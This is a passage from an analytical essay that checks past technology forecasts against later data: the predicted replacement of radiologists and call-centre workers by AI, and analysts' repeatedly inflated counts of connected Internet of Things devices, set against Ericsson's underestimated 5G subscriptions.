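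Hinton's remark combined a forecast about software with advice about people. The forecast was reasonable for a large part of the work. By 2022 many studies had found software that matched or beat radiologists and other specialists at interpreting images, usually in tests on one kind of scan. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology by 2025. Most look for only one or a few conditions, so a hospital that wanted to cover everything a radiologist might notice would have to combine many products and would still need someone to look for the rest.

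The advice was wrong. The American Medical Association counts radiologists who mainly treat patients:

| Year | Radiologists | Share of physicians in patient care |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 28,444 | 4.39% |
| 2010 | 34,230 | 4.55% |
| 2016 | 36,493 | 4.35% |
| 2019 | 37,068 | 4.26% |

Radiologists' share of all doctors fell between 2010 and 2019. If it had stayed at its 2010 level, there would have been about 2,500 more radiologists in 2019. But most of the decline came before Hinton spoke, when hospitals had hardly any software of the kind he meant.

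These counts are slow to show a change in demand, because a doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would not have finished until about 2021. Training places, pay and vacancies react faster. In 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, according to Mousa, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was about 520,000 dollars, 48 percent more than in 2015 and roughly a tenth more after inflation, which suggests that employers did not expect the job to disappear.

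Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. One study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software halved the time they need for interpretation, it would save 18 percent of their working time, and a hospital could manage the same number of scans with 18 percent fewer radiologists. If the number of scans then rose by 22 percent, it would need as many radiologists as before.

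Demand for scans is at least as important as the software. BLS says the number of radiologists depends on how much insurers pay for imaging, how fast the population ages and how many radiologists retire, none of which has to do with image recognition. Liability also matters, because a missed tumour can lead to a lawsuit. Even when software has marked the suspicious spot, a hospital wants a licensed doctor to sign the report and answer for it.

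In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to read most images together, which would make the doctors more efficient. His forecast about software holds up fairly well if it is limited to image analysis. That does not justify his advice on training, because the number of radiologists to train depends on the whole job.

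Following the advice would have worsened a shortage of radiologists. If about 3 percent retire each year and no new ones had qualified from 2021 onwards, the country would have lost about one in seven by 2026. Hinton's ten years ended in late 2026. In his 2022 article for BLS, Michael Handel had correctly expected the replacement of radiologists to be "far from realized by 2026".

### A boom in customer service

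Early forecasts about call centres were mostly vague. In *Why Call Centers Will Not Disappear as Soon as You Think*, a paper from the consultancy L.E.K. with market data up to 2016, França, Vandor and Zaffalon wrote that digitalisation, voice automation and AI put the industry "at risk of disappearing altogether". As their title suggests, they did not expect this to happen quickly. About one in a hundred European workers had a call centre job at the time. Frey and Osborne had been less certain about customer service representatives than about many other occupations, giving them a score of 0.55, well below both their high-risk line and the 0.99 they gave telemarketers.

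Companies already had phone menus that could understand a few spoken requests. Some writers expected better AI to handle the rest, but others thought customers' questions were too unpredictable for it.

For years, customer service employment seemed to support the sceptics. According to BLS, the number of customer service representatives in the United States rose from 2.25 million in 2008 to 2.97 million in 2018, one of the largest increases of the decade. This was growth of 32 percent, when BLS had projected 18 percent and total employment grew by less than 7 percent. The occupation grew even though companies moved many of these jobs abroad and put automated menus on most of their phone lines.

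The growth then ended. BLS projected that the number would fall from 3.02 million in 2019 to 2.96 million in 2029. It had already fallen to about 2.8 million by 2024, and BLS expects it to keep falling through 2034, according to the trade magazine article Contact Center Pipeline's *U.S. Outlook* (2025).

### Fewer calls for people to answer

A fall in one country could mean that the jobs have moved, so a worldwide count is a better test of whether machines are replacing people. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, put global call centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

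The timing fits AI chatbots, but it also fits a fall in demand after the pandemic, when online shopping and remote services had given call centres extra work. Comparing call centres with other office jobs helps to separate the two explanations. In middle-income countries, call centre employment kept pace with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slowdown would have affected both. A slump confined to online shopping might still explain part of the difference, but eight consecutive, deepening declines look more like a lasting change.

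Call centre companies are trying to save labour. TP, one of the largest, wants to cut its annual costs by 150 to 170 million euros through a programme that includes AI, and the head of TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. Neither figure shows that AI has replaced workers yet, since TP's is a target and TaskUs's is part of a sales pitch.

Revelio Labs found that half of the call centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Another 10.8 percent moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher.

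The Philippines seems to contradict all this. Employment in its call centre sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, while large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) contrasts the continued growth with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that customer support jobs would be "totally gone".

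One explanation from economists is that AI helps the Philippines. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia, who argued that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software makes language less of an obstacle. Earlier research found that automatically translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. On this account, AI first moves calls from places like Ohio to Manila, and the number left for human workers worldwide depends on how many AI takes over completely.

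Job growth in the Philippines also seems to be slowing. The number of workers nearly doubled in nine years, which is growth of almost 8 percent a year. The country's industry association says that firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, or about 3 percent. The figures may not cover exactly the same firms, but the gap is large. Philippine employment can keep growing for a while as the world total shrinks, if the country's share rises.

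### Wrong or only early?

The forecast that call centres might disappear can't be scored, because França and colleagues gave no date. Anyone who expected chatbots to replace the staff by about 2020 was wrong. Saying they were merely early is a weak defence, because the chatbots of 2016 mostly followed scripts, while the systems companies are installing now are based on language models, which few forecasters of the time foresaw. The decline is also still small. Global call centre employment has fallen by about 2 percent a year since its peak, and at that rate it would take some 35 years to halve, though far less if the decline keeps accelerating.

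The driving forecasts are better described as too early. Engineers solved much of the problem people described in 2016, and in the expected order, starting with motorways and well-mapped cities. But a driver deciding whether to stay in the trade mostly needs to know the timing, so an error of five or ten years matters a great deal.

The forecasts for the three jobs failed for different reasons. Self-driving trucks arrived about five years late and still work only in limited areas, and companies have barely begun to adopt them. Software could read many medical images by the forecast deadline, and hospitals bought it, but it did not displace radiologists because they had other work and more scans to read. Software could not do the work of call centre staff until about 2022. Since then, its adoption has begun to displace workers worldwide, though not yet in the Philippines.

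## Connected-device forecasts against later counts

Connected devices, like driverless trucks, arrived about five years later than forecast. Gartner forecast 20.4 billion devices for 2020, a total the world reached only in 2025. Most other forecasts for 2020 missed by more. The most famous, 50 billion, was roughly two to three times the actual count, even when that count includes phones and computers.

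### Where 50 billion came from

Ericsson, a Swedish maker of mobile network equipment, was among the first to use the figure of 50 billion connected devices. In February 2010, it told the telecoms industry in *Transformation of people, business and society through broadband* (2010) that connecting that many devices would require new technology and business models. Two months later, the press release *CEO to shareholders* (2010) repeated the company's "vision of 50 billion connections by 2020". This vision was not quite a forecast, and the press release contained no calculation.

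*The Internet of Things*, a white paper for Cisco (Evans, 2011), estimated that there were 12.5 billion connected devices in 2010, including phones and computers, and forecast 25 billion for 2015 and 50 billion for 2020. The method it describes starts with 500 million devices in 2003 and assumes that the number doubles every 5.32 years, the rate Chinese researchers had found for the size of the internet.

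That method gives 4.6 billion devices for 2020, not 50 billion, because the number doubles only 3.2 times between 2003 and 2020. For 2010 it gives 1.25 billion, a tenth of the number in the paper. But starting from 12.5 billion in 2010, it gives 24 billion for 2015 and 46 billion for 2020, close to the published forecast. A misplaced decimal point would explain the tenfold difference, although Evans attributed the 12.5 billion to the rapid spread of smartphones and tablets.

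Cisco (2013) estimated that about 10 billion things were connected "today", fewer than Evans had given for 2010 in Cisco's earlier white paper. Slides from Cisco (2013) still showed 50 billion for 2020, now labelled "smart objects".

By 2016 both originators of the 50 billion forecast had lowered it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016), Evans now expected 30 billion devices in 2020, and Ericsson expected 28 billion in 2021. The article also mentioned a 2012 IBM forecast of a trillion connected devices by 2015. People kept quoting the 50 billion figure anyway. The telecoms blog 3G4G (2021) described a recent exchange with someone who believed that there had actually been 50 billion devices in 2020.

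### What counts as a device

The later forecasts were mostly for the Internet of Things (IoT), a loose name for connected objects such as electricity meters, televisions and factory sensors. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count phones. Gartner (2013) and the research firm IDC left out phones and computers. The research firm IHS included them, according to IEEE Spectrum, although it called its total a forecast of IoT devices. The choice makes a large difference to the total. In 2016 Gartner put the number of devices at 6.4 billion and IHS put it at 17.6 billion.

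Definitions could also change within a single firm. Four months after Gartner had excluded smartphones from its total of 26 billion, its *Licensing and Entitlement Management Is One of the Keys* (2014) gave the same total for devices "ranging from smartphones to medical robotics". Early in 2017, IHS expected 20 billion devices by the end of that year, according to Tomás's *Study forecasts global IoT connected devices will reach 20 billion in 2017* (2017). In October, IHS Markit's *Number of Connected IoT Devices Will Surge to 125 Billion by 2030* (2017) gave nearly 27 billion for the same year. The number of devices could not have grown by a third in a few months, so the firm had probably changed what it counted.

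Counting simple sensors changes the total even more than counting phones. A factory may have dozens of them wired to one control box, and only the box is on the internet. IoT Analytics (2024), a German research firm, counts the box but not the sensors wired to it. It found 16.6 billion devices in 2023 and left out another 23.4 billion wired sensors and similar parts, which would have raised the total to 40 billion. IDC made a similar distinction in 2013, when it forecast 212 billion "things" for 2020, of which 30.1 billion would be connected.

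All these totals describe the *installed base*, the number of devices in use at a given date. According to IEEE Spectrum, many analysts start from manufacturers' sales, subtract the devices that owners replace or throw away, and add what remains from earlier years. Some also estimate what share of devices buyers ever connect. IHS assumed 90 percent for phones and other communications devices, but perhaps only 50 percent for internet-capable gadgets in cars. For a billion car gadgets, assuming 90 percent instead of 50 would add 400 million to the total.

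### How many devices there were in 2020

Four trackers published 2020 totals for IoT devices rather than all connected devices. 3G4G collected the figures published by Ericsson and GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

| Tracker | IoT devices in 2020 | Using mobile networks |
|---|---|---|
| ABI Research | 6.6 billion | 0.84 billion |
| IoT Analytics | 11.3 billion | |
| Ericsson | 12.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
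| GSMA | 13.1 billion | 1.9 billion |

The lowest total, ABI Research's 6.6 billion, may be a mistake. ABI describes its 840 million mobile-network devices as just under 8 percent of all IoT devices, but 840 million is 12.7 percent of 6.6 billion. The 840 million looks sound because it matches the growth ABI reports since 2014, so the error must be in the total or the percentage. If the percentage is right, the total should be about 10.6 billion, which is much closer to the other trackers' counts. But ABI also found only about half as many mobile-network devices as the other trackers did, so its total could really be that low. The scores below use the other three counts, which range from 11.3 to 13.1 billion. If 6.6 billion is correct, the forecasts did far worse than these scores indicate.

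Much of the remaining spread probably comes from devices that use Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or other short-range radio, which made up 86 percent of Ericsson's total. Mobile operators have no record of a Wi-Fi light bulb, for example, because it connects through the owner's router. They do have records of devices on mobile networks, which need subscriptions, though an analyst quoted by 3G4G warned that some figures for these devices include SIM cards that customers have bought but not yet activated.

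The total has since nearly doubled. IoT Analytics counted 12.2 billion devices in 2021, 14.3 billion in 2022 and 16.6 billion in 2023. The firm's *State of IoT 2025* (2025) gave 18.5 billion for 2024 and, using data from the first half of 2025, projected 21.1 billion for the end of that year. Salivio's *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy* (2026) says a later report from the firm gave the same number as the year-end total.

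Two other trackers came close to that figure. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) counted 21 billion, and Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook*, from its June 2026 mobility report, counted 22.3 billion. Their agreement is partly luck, because Ericsson counted 4.5 billion devices on mobile networks and Transforma only 2.4 billion, a wider gap than the one between their totals. A fourth firm, Analysys Mason, put all IoT connections in 2025 at just "more than 4 billion" (Saunders, 2026, *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*). Its figure is probably so much lower because it leaves out short-range devices.

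### Gartner's 20.4 billion, worked through

In February 2017 Gartner forecast that 8.4 billion connected things would be in use that year and 20.4 billion "by 2020". The forecast is about adoption and gives a clear number and a fairly clear date. Installed-base totals usually refer to the end of the year, so "by 2020" most naturally means by the end of 2020. Gartner left out phones and computers, as the trackers do, so the trackers' counts are a reasonable test of the forecast.

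Gartner forecast that the number of connected devices would grow from 8.4 billion in 2017 to 20.4 billion in 2020. This required growth of 34 percent a year, up from the 31 percent Gartner estimated for 2017. If 8.4 billion was right for 2017, the later counts imply growth of only 10 to 16 percent a year.

The forecast of 20.4 billion devices was 1.56 times GSMA's count of 13.1 billion and 1.81 times IoT Analytics' count of 11.3 billion. IoT Analytics' series passes 20.4 billion around September 2025, nearly five years late if "by 2020" means the end of that year and nearly six if it means the start.

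Gartner's definition may have been broader than the trackers', which would make the forecast look worse than it was. The firm's own later figures help to check this. Gartner (2019), using a new method, expected 5.8 billion business and automotive devices in 2020. Excluding automotive devices, which the firm had apparently grouped with consumer goods in 2017, leaves 5.3 billion. The 2017 forecast for business devices was 7.6 billion, or 1.4 times as many. The 2019 figure was still a forecast and covers only part of the market, but the comparison suggests that differing definitions explain some of the miss but not most of it.

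The pandemic explains very little of the error in Gartner's forecast, which was at least 7.3 billion devices too high. ABI Research's *COVID-19 Pandemic Hits the IoT* (2020) forecast that the pandemic would reduce that year's net addition of devices by 18 percent, and IoT Analytics' count for 2020 was 0.4 billion below the forecast it had made in the middle of the year.

Simple extrapolations would have been closer than Gartner's forecast, which was 56 to 81 percent too high. Continued growth of 31 percent a year gives 18.9 billion devices in 2020, which is still far too many. Gartner's figures show an increase of 2 billion devices in 2017, and adding another 2 billion each year gives 14.4 billion in 2020, which is 10 to 27 percent too high.

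### The other forecasts for 2020

Forecasts that included phones and computers should be compared with a count that also includes them, but the trackers do not provide one. ABI Research's *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* (2014) allows a rough estimate. Smartphones, computers and similar "hub" devices made up 44 percent of the 16 billion wireless devices that ABI counted in 2014, or about 7 billion. ABI expected them to make up 32 percent of 40.9 billion in 2020, or about 13 billion. The true number of hub devices in 2020 was probably between those two figures. Adding 7 billion to the lowest of the three counts and 13 billion to the highest gives a range of 18 to 26 billion devices of all kinds.

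| Forecast for 2020 | Devices | Ratio to later counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Without phones and computers* | | |
| IDC, 2013 | 30.1 billion | 2.3–2.7 |
| IDC, as reported in 2016 | 28.1 billion | 2.1–2.5 |
| ABI Research, 2014, without hub devices | 27.8 billion | 2.1–2.5 |
| Gartner, 2013 | 26 billion | 2.0–2.3 |
| Gartner, 2014 | 25 billion | 1.9–2.2 |
| Gartner, 2017 | 20.4 billion | 1.6–1.8 |
| *With phones and computers* | | |
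| Ericsson, 2010, and Cisco, 2011 | 50 billion | 1.9–2.7 |
| ABI Research, 2014, all wireless devices | 40.9 billion | 1.6–2.2 |
| IHS, 2016 | 30.7 billion | 1.2–1.7 |

Every forecast in the table was too high. The ratios for the lower group are less certain, but adding any plausible number of phones would still leave the total below 50 billion. Cisco's forecast was already too high at the halfway point. Evans had predicted 25 billion devices for 2015, but IHS estimated the total at 15.4 billion, including phones. Ericsson's vision was least accurate for mobile connections, the kind the company's equipment serves. According to 3G4G, people expected most of the 50 billion to use mobile networks, but fewer than 2 billion IoT devices did in 2020.

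Juniper Research's forecast was too high, but by how much depends on what the firm meant to count. According to i-SCOOP (2016), it expected more than 46 billion devices, sensors and actuators (parts that act on a signal, such as motorised valves) in 2021. That is 3.8 times IoT Analytics' count of 12.2 billion for that year. But if Juniper meant to include every wired sensor, the better comparison is the 40 billion such devices and parts in 2023, and the forecast was perhaps only a few years early.

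A forecast for one category can be much less accurate than the forecast for the total. In 2014, Gartner forecast 3.5 billion connected automotive objects for 2020. Its 2019 forecast for the same year was 0.47 billion, less than a seventh as many.

### Smaller totals, similar growth

At the end of 2016, i-SCOOP observed that analysts' revisions to their forecasts for 2020 were "never going up, always down". Gartner lowered its forecast from 25 billion devices in 2014 to 20.8 billion in Gartner (2015) and 20.4 billion in 2017. Gartner (2018) gave no figure for 2020, but steady growth between its figures for 2019 and 2021 would imply about 18.8 billion. IHS Markit became an exception in October 2017, when it published figures that imply about 38 billion devices in 2020, up from its earlier forecast of 30.7 billion.

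The growth rate behind these totals hardly moved:

| Published | Starting point | Forecast | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 0.9 billion in 2009 | 26 billion in 2020 | 36% |
| November 2014 | 4.9 billion in 2015 | 25 billion in 2020 | 39% |
| November 2015 | 4.9 billion in 2015 | 20.8 billion in 2020 | 34% |
| February 2017 | 8.4 billion in 2017 | 20.4 billion in 2020 | 34% |
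| November 2018 | 14.2 billion in 2019 | 25 billion in 2021 | 33% |

Gartner made its largest cut between its 2014 and 2015 forecasts. Its estimate for 2015 stayed at 4.9 billion, so the cut came from lower expected growth. Consumer goods and cars accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction. After that, Gartner continued to forecast annual growth of about a third in the total.

Forecasts made closer to their target year were therefore not much more accurate. In 2018 Gartner forecast 25 billion connected devices for 2021, about twice the number IoT Analytics later counted. At the end of 2025, the three trackers with totals above 20 billion all still counted fewer than 25 billion.

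### Forecasts for 2025

IHS made the boldest forecast for 2025, predicting in August 2015 that there would be more than 75 billion devices (AIwire, 2015). The firm looked ten years ahead instead of the usual five because many of the investments would take that long. IHS's *Tech Companies Creating Strategic Platforms to Support the Internet of Things* (2016) put the number at 75.4 billion.

Ericsson's count for 2025 is 22.3 billion devices. Adding 13 billion phones and computers brings the total to about 35 billion, and the IHS forecast was more than double that. Even with the 23 billion wired sensors that IoT Analytics leaves out, the total would be under 60 billion. IHS had one of the better forecasts for 2020, but it expected growth to rise from 15 percent a year before 2020 to 20 percent a year afterwards. IoT Analytics' counts grew by about 13 percent a year.

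The IHS Markit forecast of 125 billion devices is for 2030, so it cannot yet be checked against an actual count. Steady growth towards that total would have meant about 69 billion devices by 2025. IoT Analytics now expects 39 billion in 2030.

In 2018 IoT Analytics forecast about 21.5 billion connected devices for 2025, about 2% more than the 21.1 billion it later reported. At the growth rate the firm now expects, the total would pass 21.5 billion about two months later than forecast. Both figures come from IoT Analytics and use its own definition, but Transforma's and Ericsson's totals support the result.

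In 2020 the firm raised its forecast for 2025 to 30.9 billion devices. It lowered the forecast to 27.1 billion in 2021, and by September 2024 it was back to about 21.4 billion. Either the firm changed its definition or the accuracy of the 2018 forecast was partly luck, since the 2020 forecast, made with more data, was 46 percent too high. IDC's forecast was even less accurate. *IoT device install base to hit 55.9bn by 2025* (Bushell-Embling, 2020) reports that in July 2020 IDC forecast 55.9 billion connected devices, three-quarters of them connected to an IoT platform. Those three-quarters alone would be 42 billion, nearly twice Ericsson's count.

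## Why vendor and analyst projections missed, and which did not

Most device forecasts were too high because forecasters assumed that people and firms would buy many kinds of connected object that few of them had a use for. Expensive connections, competing technical standards and commercial enthusiasm added to the error, but none of them explains it alone. Self-interest does not fully explain it either, although the forecasters sold network equipment or market research. Ericsson, which helped originate the 50 billion figure, also forecast 5G subscriptions every year from 2015 to 2019, and its forecasts were too low every time.

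### Twenty billion missing mobile connections

Hunn writes in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion* that the original forecast of 50 billion included about 20 billion objects with their own connection to a mobile network. In late 2015 Ericsson cut that 20 billion to just over 1 billion. Ericsson's own count for 2020 was 1.6 billion, so the first forecast was about 12 times too high and the second somewhat too low.

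Ericsson still expected roughly 20 billion objects, but most would now use Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a cable to reach a gateway, such as a home router or a car's modem, which would pass on their data. Hunn estimated that the remaining 1.3 billion mobile connections would consist of about 500 million alarms, trackers and similar devices, 200 million smart meters and 600 million gateways, a third of them in cars. Each gateway would have to serve 30 to 50 sensors, and the car was the only growing use Hunn knew of with that many.

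Cost is a good explanation for the missing mobile connections. Most of the 20 billion depended on a cheap, low-power, long-range radio, and Hunn blames the mobile industry for failing to develop one in time. Ericsson (2026) puts the price of a basic 4G module at a few dollars, but doesn't expect the low-cost 5G equivalent to reach its full commercial potential before 2028. The subscription can cost far more than the module. Operators hoped to earn about a dollar a month from each device, or about 120 dollars over ten years, which is a large expense for a light bulb, though not for a lorry.

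But the number of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, which need no subscription of their own, also fell short. Ericsson's reduced forecast implied almost 19 billion of them in 2020. *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?* (Rogerson, 2020) reports that the company counted 12.5 billion that January, and its later figures for 2020 imply fewer than 11 billion. The forecast was therefore at least 1.5 times the actual number, even though connecting these devices cost almost nothing.

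Weak demand explains more of the gap. Stephen Carson, a marketing manager at Ericsson, told Rogerson that the 50 billion forecast was based on almost everyone having about ten devices connected to a router or phone. He said this had happened in many rich countries, but not in Africa and other poorer regions.

Africa can account for only part of the shortfall. By Carson's count, the world had nearly 23 billion connected devices, including phones, 27 billion fewer than forecast. About 1.35 billion people lived in Africa, so ten devices each would have added at most 13.5 billion, half the shortfall. Forecasters in 2010 also could have known that many people in poor countries could not afford ten connected devices.

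Hunn expected the mobile part of the market in 2020 to look much as it did in 2015, with most connections in vehicles, meters and industrial equipment, where a firm earns or saves enough to pay for them. The count of 1.6 billion is consistent with that. Demand has since grown mostly in North East Asia, which had around 70 percent of the 4.5 billion IoT devices on mobile networks at the end of 2025. All other regions had about 1.35 billion combined, roughly what Ericsson had expected for the whole world five years earlier.

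### Rival standards and security

A manufacturer who wanted to connect a cheap sensor in 2016 had to choose a standard without knowing which would last. The mobile industry offered LTE-M and NB-IoT, while Sigfox, LoRa and Ingenu came from outside it. Hunn pointed out that each needed its own chips, networks and sales volume before prices could fall, and that several were bound to fail. A buyer who chose the wrong one could end up with thousands of sensors and no network, so it made sense to wait.

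NB-IoT and LTE-M, the standards designed for simple sensors, still connect a minority of the IoT devices on mobile networks. Of the 4.5 billion such devices in 2025, 2.6 billion used ordinary 4G or 5G. The remaining 1.9 billion include old devices on 2G and 3G as well as those on NB-IoT and LTE-M.

A single standard can speed adoption, as it has with phones. In a review of its first ten years of forecasts, Ericsson concluded that once a mobile standard is global and covers enough of the population, uptake can exceed even the most optimistic forecasts. This happened with 4G in 2014 and 2015, when coverage reached about 40 percent of the world's population. But Wi-Fi and Bluetooth were global standards long before 2020, and the devices that use them also missed their forecast. Competing standards therefore probably held back sensors on mobile networks much more than the total.

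There is less evidence on security. In 2016 IEEE Spectrum listed it among the challenges for the next ten billion devices, along with powering and disposing of them. Fear of hackers surely deterred some buyers, but the list does not show how many, so the effect on the total is unknown.

### How a vision became a forecast

Carson's main defence was that the 50 billion figure was a vision, not a prediction. He said Ericsson had made real predictions only from 2015, and that these were "basically right". Rogerson replied that by vision Carson meant a guess.

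Ericsson treated its vision of 50 billion connected devices by 2020 as something it could measure progress towards. In 2015 it still expected to reach 50 billion, but no longer by 2020. It forecast 26 billion for that year and said this confirmed that "we are well on the way to reaching the vision of 50 billion", according to Total Telecom's *Ericsson in U-turn over 50bn connected devices prediction*.

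Carson's claim about the later predictions is fair for the total. The prediction of 26 billion was about 13 percent above the 23 billion that Carson counted at the start of 2020. In November 2016, Ericsson's *5G subscriptions to reach half a billion in 2022* (2016) forecast 18 billion IoT devices in 2022, 26 percent more than the 14.3 billion that IoT Analytics later counted. It also forecast 1.5 billion IoT devices on mobile networks in 2022. The world had already passed that number in 2020, so this forecast was too low, whereas an earlier one from Ericsson had been 12 times too high.

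Other organisations went on repeating the 50 billion. *Sketching out the Internet of Things trendline*, a 2015 commentary from the Brookings think tank, compared more than 30 sources and found that industry documents had "parroted" the figure. It still treated the industry's attachment to the number as a sign of credibility, and rated figures from Intel and Cisco among the most reliable. Cisco was the other source of the 50 billion, and Evans, who wrote its version, told IEEE Spectrum that people latch onto numbers that are hard to fathom.

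Repetition helps to explain why Ericsson's figure lasted, but it explains the analysts' own forecasts less well, because they differed from that figure and from each other. Hunn thinks most analysts followed Ericsson's lead with totals of 30 to 50 billion, and some may have hesitated to publish a number that looked low beside Ericsson's. But Gartner's forecast of 26 billion was about half of Ericsson's and still at least twice the later counts.

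A more basic problem was that forecasters disagreed about how many devices were already connected. In the Brookings list, compiled in 2015, estimates for that year ranged from 4.9 billion to 25 billion, partly because the lowest one excluded phones. But a forecaster who doesn't know the current total to within a factor of five can get the growth rate right and still miss badly. Many of the sources did not explain their methods or kept them behind a paywall.

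Only some connected devices could be counted directly. A 2012 scan of the internet found 1.3 billion devices with an address, while another source put the number of connected devices that year at 8.7 billion. Such a scan misses most devices behind home routers, where many share one address, so the true number was probably well above 1.3 billion.

### Did commercial interest inflate the numbers?

The companies that published device forecasts had financial reasons to favor large ones. Ericsson, for example, sold equipment to mobile operators. At a dollar a month each, 20 billion mobile connections would have brought those operators about $240 billion a year. Hunn compared this with the $1.445 trillion that operators were expected to earn worldwide in 2020, which was about six times as much.

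There is also some evidence that financial interests affect forecasts. Janna Anderson of Elon University, who helped survey more than 1,600 experts in 2013 about the future of connected devices, told IEEE Spectrum that people who market the technology, or whose income depends on it, were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions. Brookings described some of its sources as sales projections that were "often aspirational". By contrast, Peter Middleton of Gartner said its forecasts were meant to help companies and investors decide whether to enter a market. Any clients who built factories based on Gartner's forecasts would not have seen the errors until years later.

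If commercial interest were the main cause of the error, Ericsson's 5G forecasts should also have been too high, because 5G equipment was its next big product. Ericsson (2015) forecast 150 million subscriptions for 2021. A year later it expected 550 million for 2022, and Ericsson (2017) expected 1 billion for 2023. Ericsson (2018) expected 1.5 billion for 2024, and Ericsson (2019) published a forecast for 2025.

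Actual 5G subscriptions reached an estimated 660 million at the end of 2021 (Ericsson, 2021) and just over 1 billion at the end of 2022 (Ericsson, 2023). They rose to 1.6 billion in 2023, according to Telematics Wire's *610m new 5G subscribers in 2023*, and 2.96 billion in 2025, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026). About 660 million of the 2025 total were new that year, which implies 2.3 billion for 2024.

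| Forecast made in November | Target year | 5G subscriptions forecast | Later count | Forecast as share of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2021 | 150 million | 660 million | 23% |
| 2016 | 2022 | 550 million | 1 billion | 55% |
| 2017 | 2023 | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 63% |
| 2018 | 2024 | 1.5 billion | 2.3 billion | 65% |
| 2019 | 2025 | 2.6 billion | 2.96 billion | 88% |

Ericsson may have kept its earliest 5G forecasts low because it was still selling 4G equipment in 2015 and a bold forecast might have persuaded operators to wait. That doesn't explain its 2019 forecast, which was still 12 percent too low even though operators were already buying 5G networks. Ericsson had also underestimated 4G, forecasting 510 million subscriptions for 2016 when the outcome was 2 billion.

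A company's interests may have more influence on which numbers it advertises. Ericsson promoted the 50 billion figure for years but announced the cut in mobile connections so quietly that, according to Hunn, almost nobody analysed it. In 2021 the company published a table comparing its old forecasts with the outcomes, which is more than most forecasters do. The table covers subscriptions and traffic but not connected objects, and its oldest forecasts date from November 2011, the year after Ericsson presented its 50 billion vision.

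### Upgrades and new products

All five 5G forecasts in the table looked about six years ahead, so a shorter horizon cannot explain why they improved. They improved as the technology developed. 5G had no agreed standard in 2015. In 2017 the industry agreed to finish the standard sooner, which Ericsson says made uptake faster than anyone could have predicted two years before. By 2019 the first networks were running and phone makers were selling 5G phones. That June, Ericsson (2019) raised its forecast for 2024 from 1.5 to 1.9 billion, seven months after publishing the lower number, because early sales were so strong. Gartner's revisions, by contrast, brought its device forecasts little closer to the later counts.

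Ericsson's other forecasts show which quantities were easy to predict. The errors here are percentages of the outcome:

| Quantity | Forecast made | Target year | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone subscriptions | 2015 | 2021 | 6.4 billion | 6.3 billion | +2% |
| Smartphone subscriptions | 2019 | 2025 | 7.4 billion | 7.47 billion | −1% |
| All mobile subscriptions | 2015 | 2021 | 9.1 billion | 8.1 billion | +12% |
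| IoT devices on mobile networks | 2019 | 2025 | 5 billion | 4.5 billion | +11% |
| Home broadband over mobile networks | 2019 | 2025 | 160 million | 185 million | −14% |
| Laptops and tablets on mobile networks | 2011 | 2016 | 550 million | 180 million | +206% |
| 4G subscriptions | 2011 | 2016 | 510 million | 2 billion | −75% |

The two largest errors were in opposite directions, probably because getting 4G on a phone required less of the customer than getting it on a laptop. Someone who replaced a worn-out phone in 2015 often got 4G with the new one, whether or not they cared about it. A laptop with its own mobile connection required a separate decision and usually a separate bill, and most people found they could share their phone's connection over Wi-Fi instead. Ericsson had based its forecast on the market of 2011, when a small number of laptop users generated most of the data traffic.

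Most connected objects are like the laptops. A household needs a reason to buy a smart lock, whereas it will replace its phones anyway. Forecasters who expected locks, lamps and fridges to spread as fast as smartphones had were therefore extrapolating from the wrong kind of product. The pattern has exceptions, such as Ericsson's 2016 forecast, which was too low for IoT devices on mobile networks. But it fits both the overestimates for devices and the underestimates for 5G, and forecasters' self-interest does not fit both.

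Smartphone forecasts also had better data behind them, because operators have records of subscriptions but not of most connected objects. Ericsson, whose equipment carried 40 percent of the world's mobile traffic in 2015, could also measure live networks. *Global Forecast Review* (2020), from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, describes comparing each operator's reported connections with the forecast for that operator. This can reveal errors within months.

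Even with good data, the forecasts were less precise than the table suggests. In November 2015 Ericsson also expected smartphone subscriptions to reach 4 billion during 2016. The actual number was 3.7 billion, so this one-year forecast was 8 percent too high. The six-year forecast was only 2 percent too high, and some of that accuracy must be luck.

A fixed definition also helps. Ericsson counts a 5G subscription only if the customer has a device that meets the published standard and connects to a 5G network, and none of the device forecasts used a definition as exact. Even subscription counts are not entirely clear-cut, though. Ericsson's forecast of all mobile subscriptions for 2021 was a billion too high, partly because the company misjudged how many people would keep two SIM cards or leave an old one unused.

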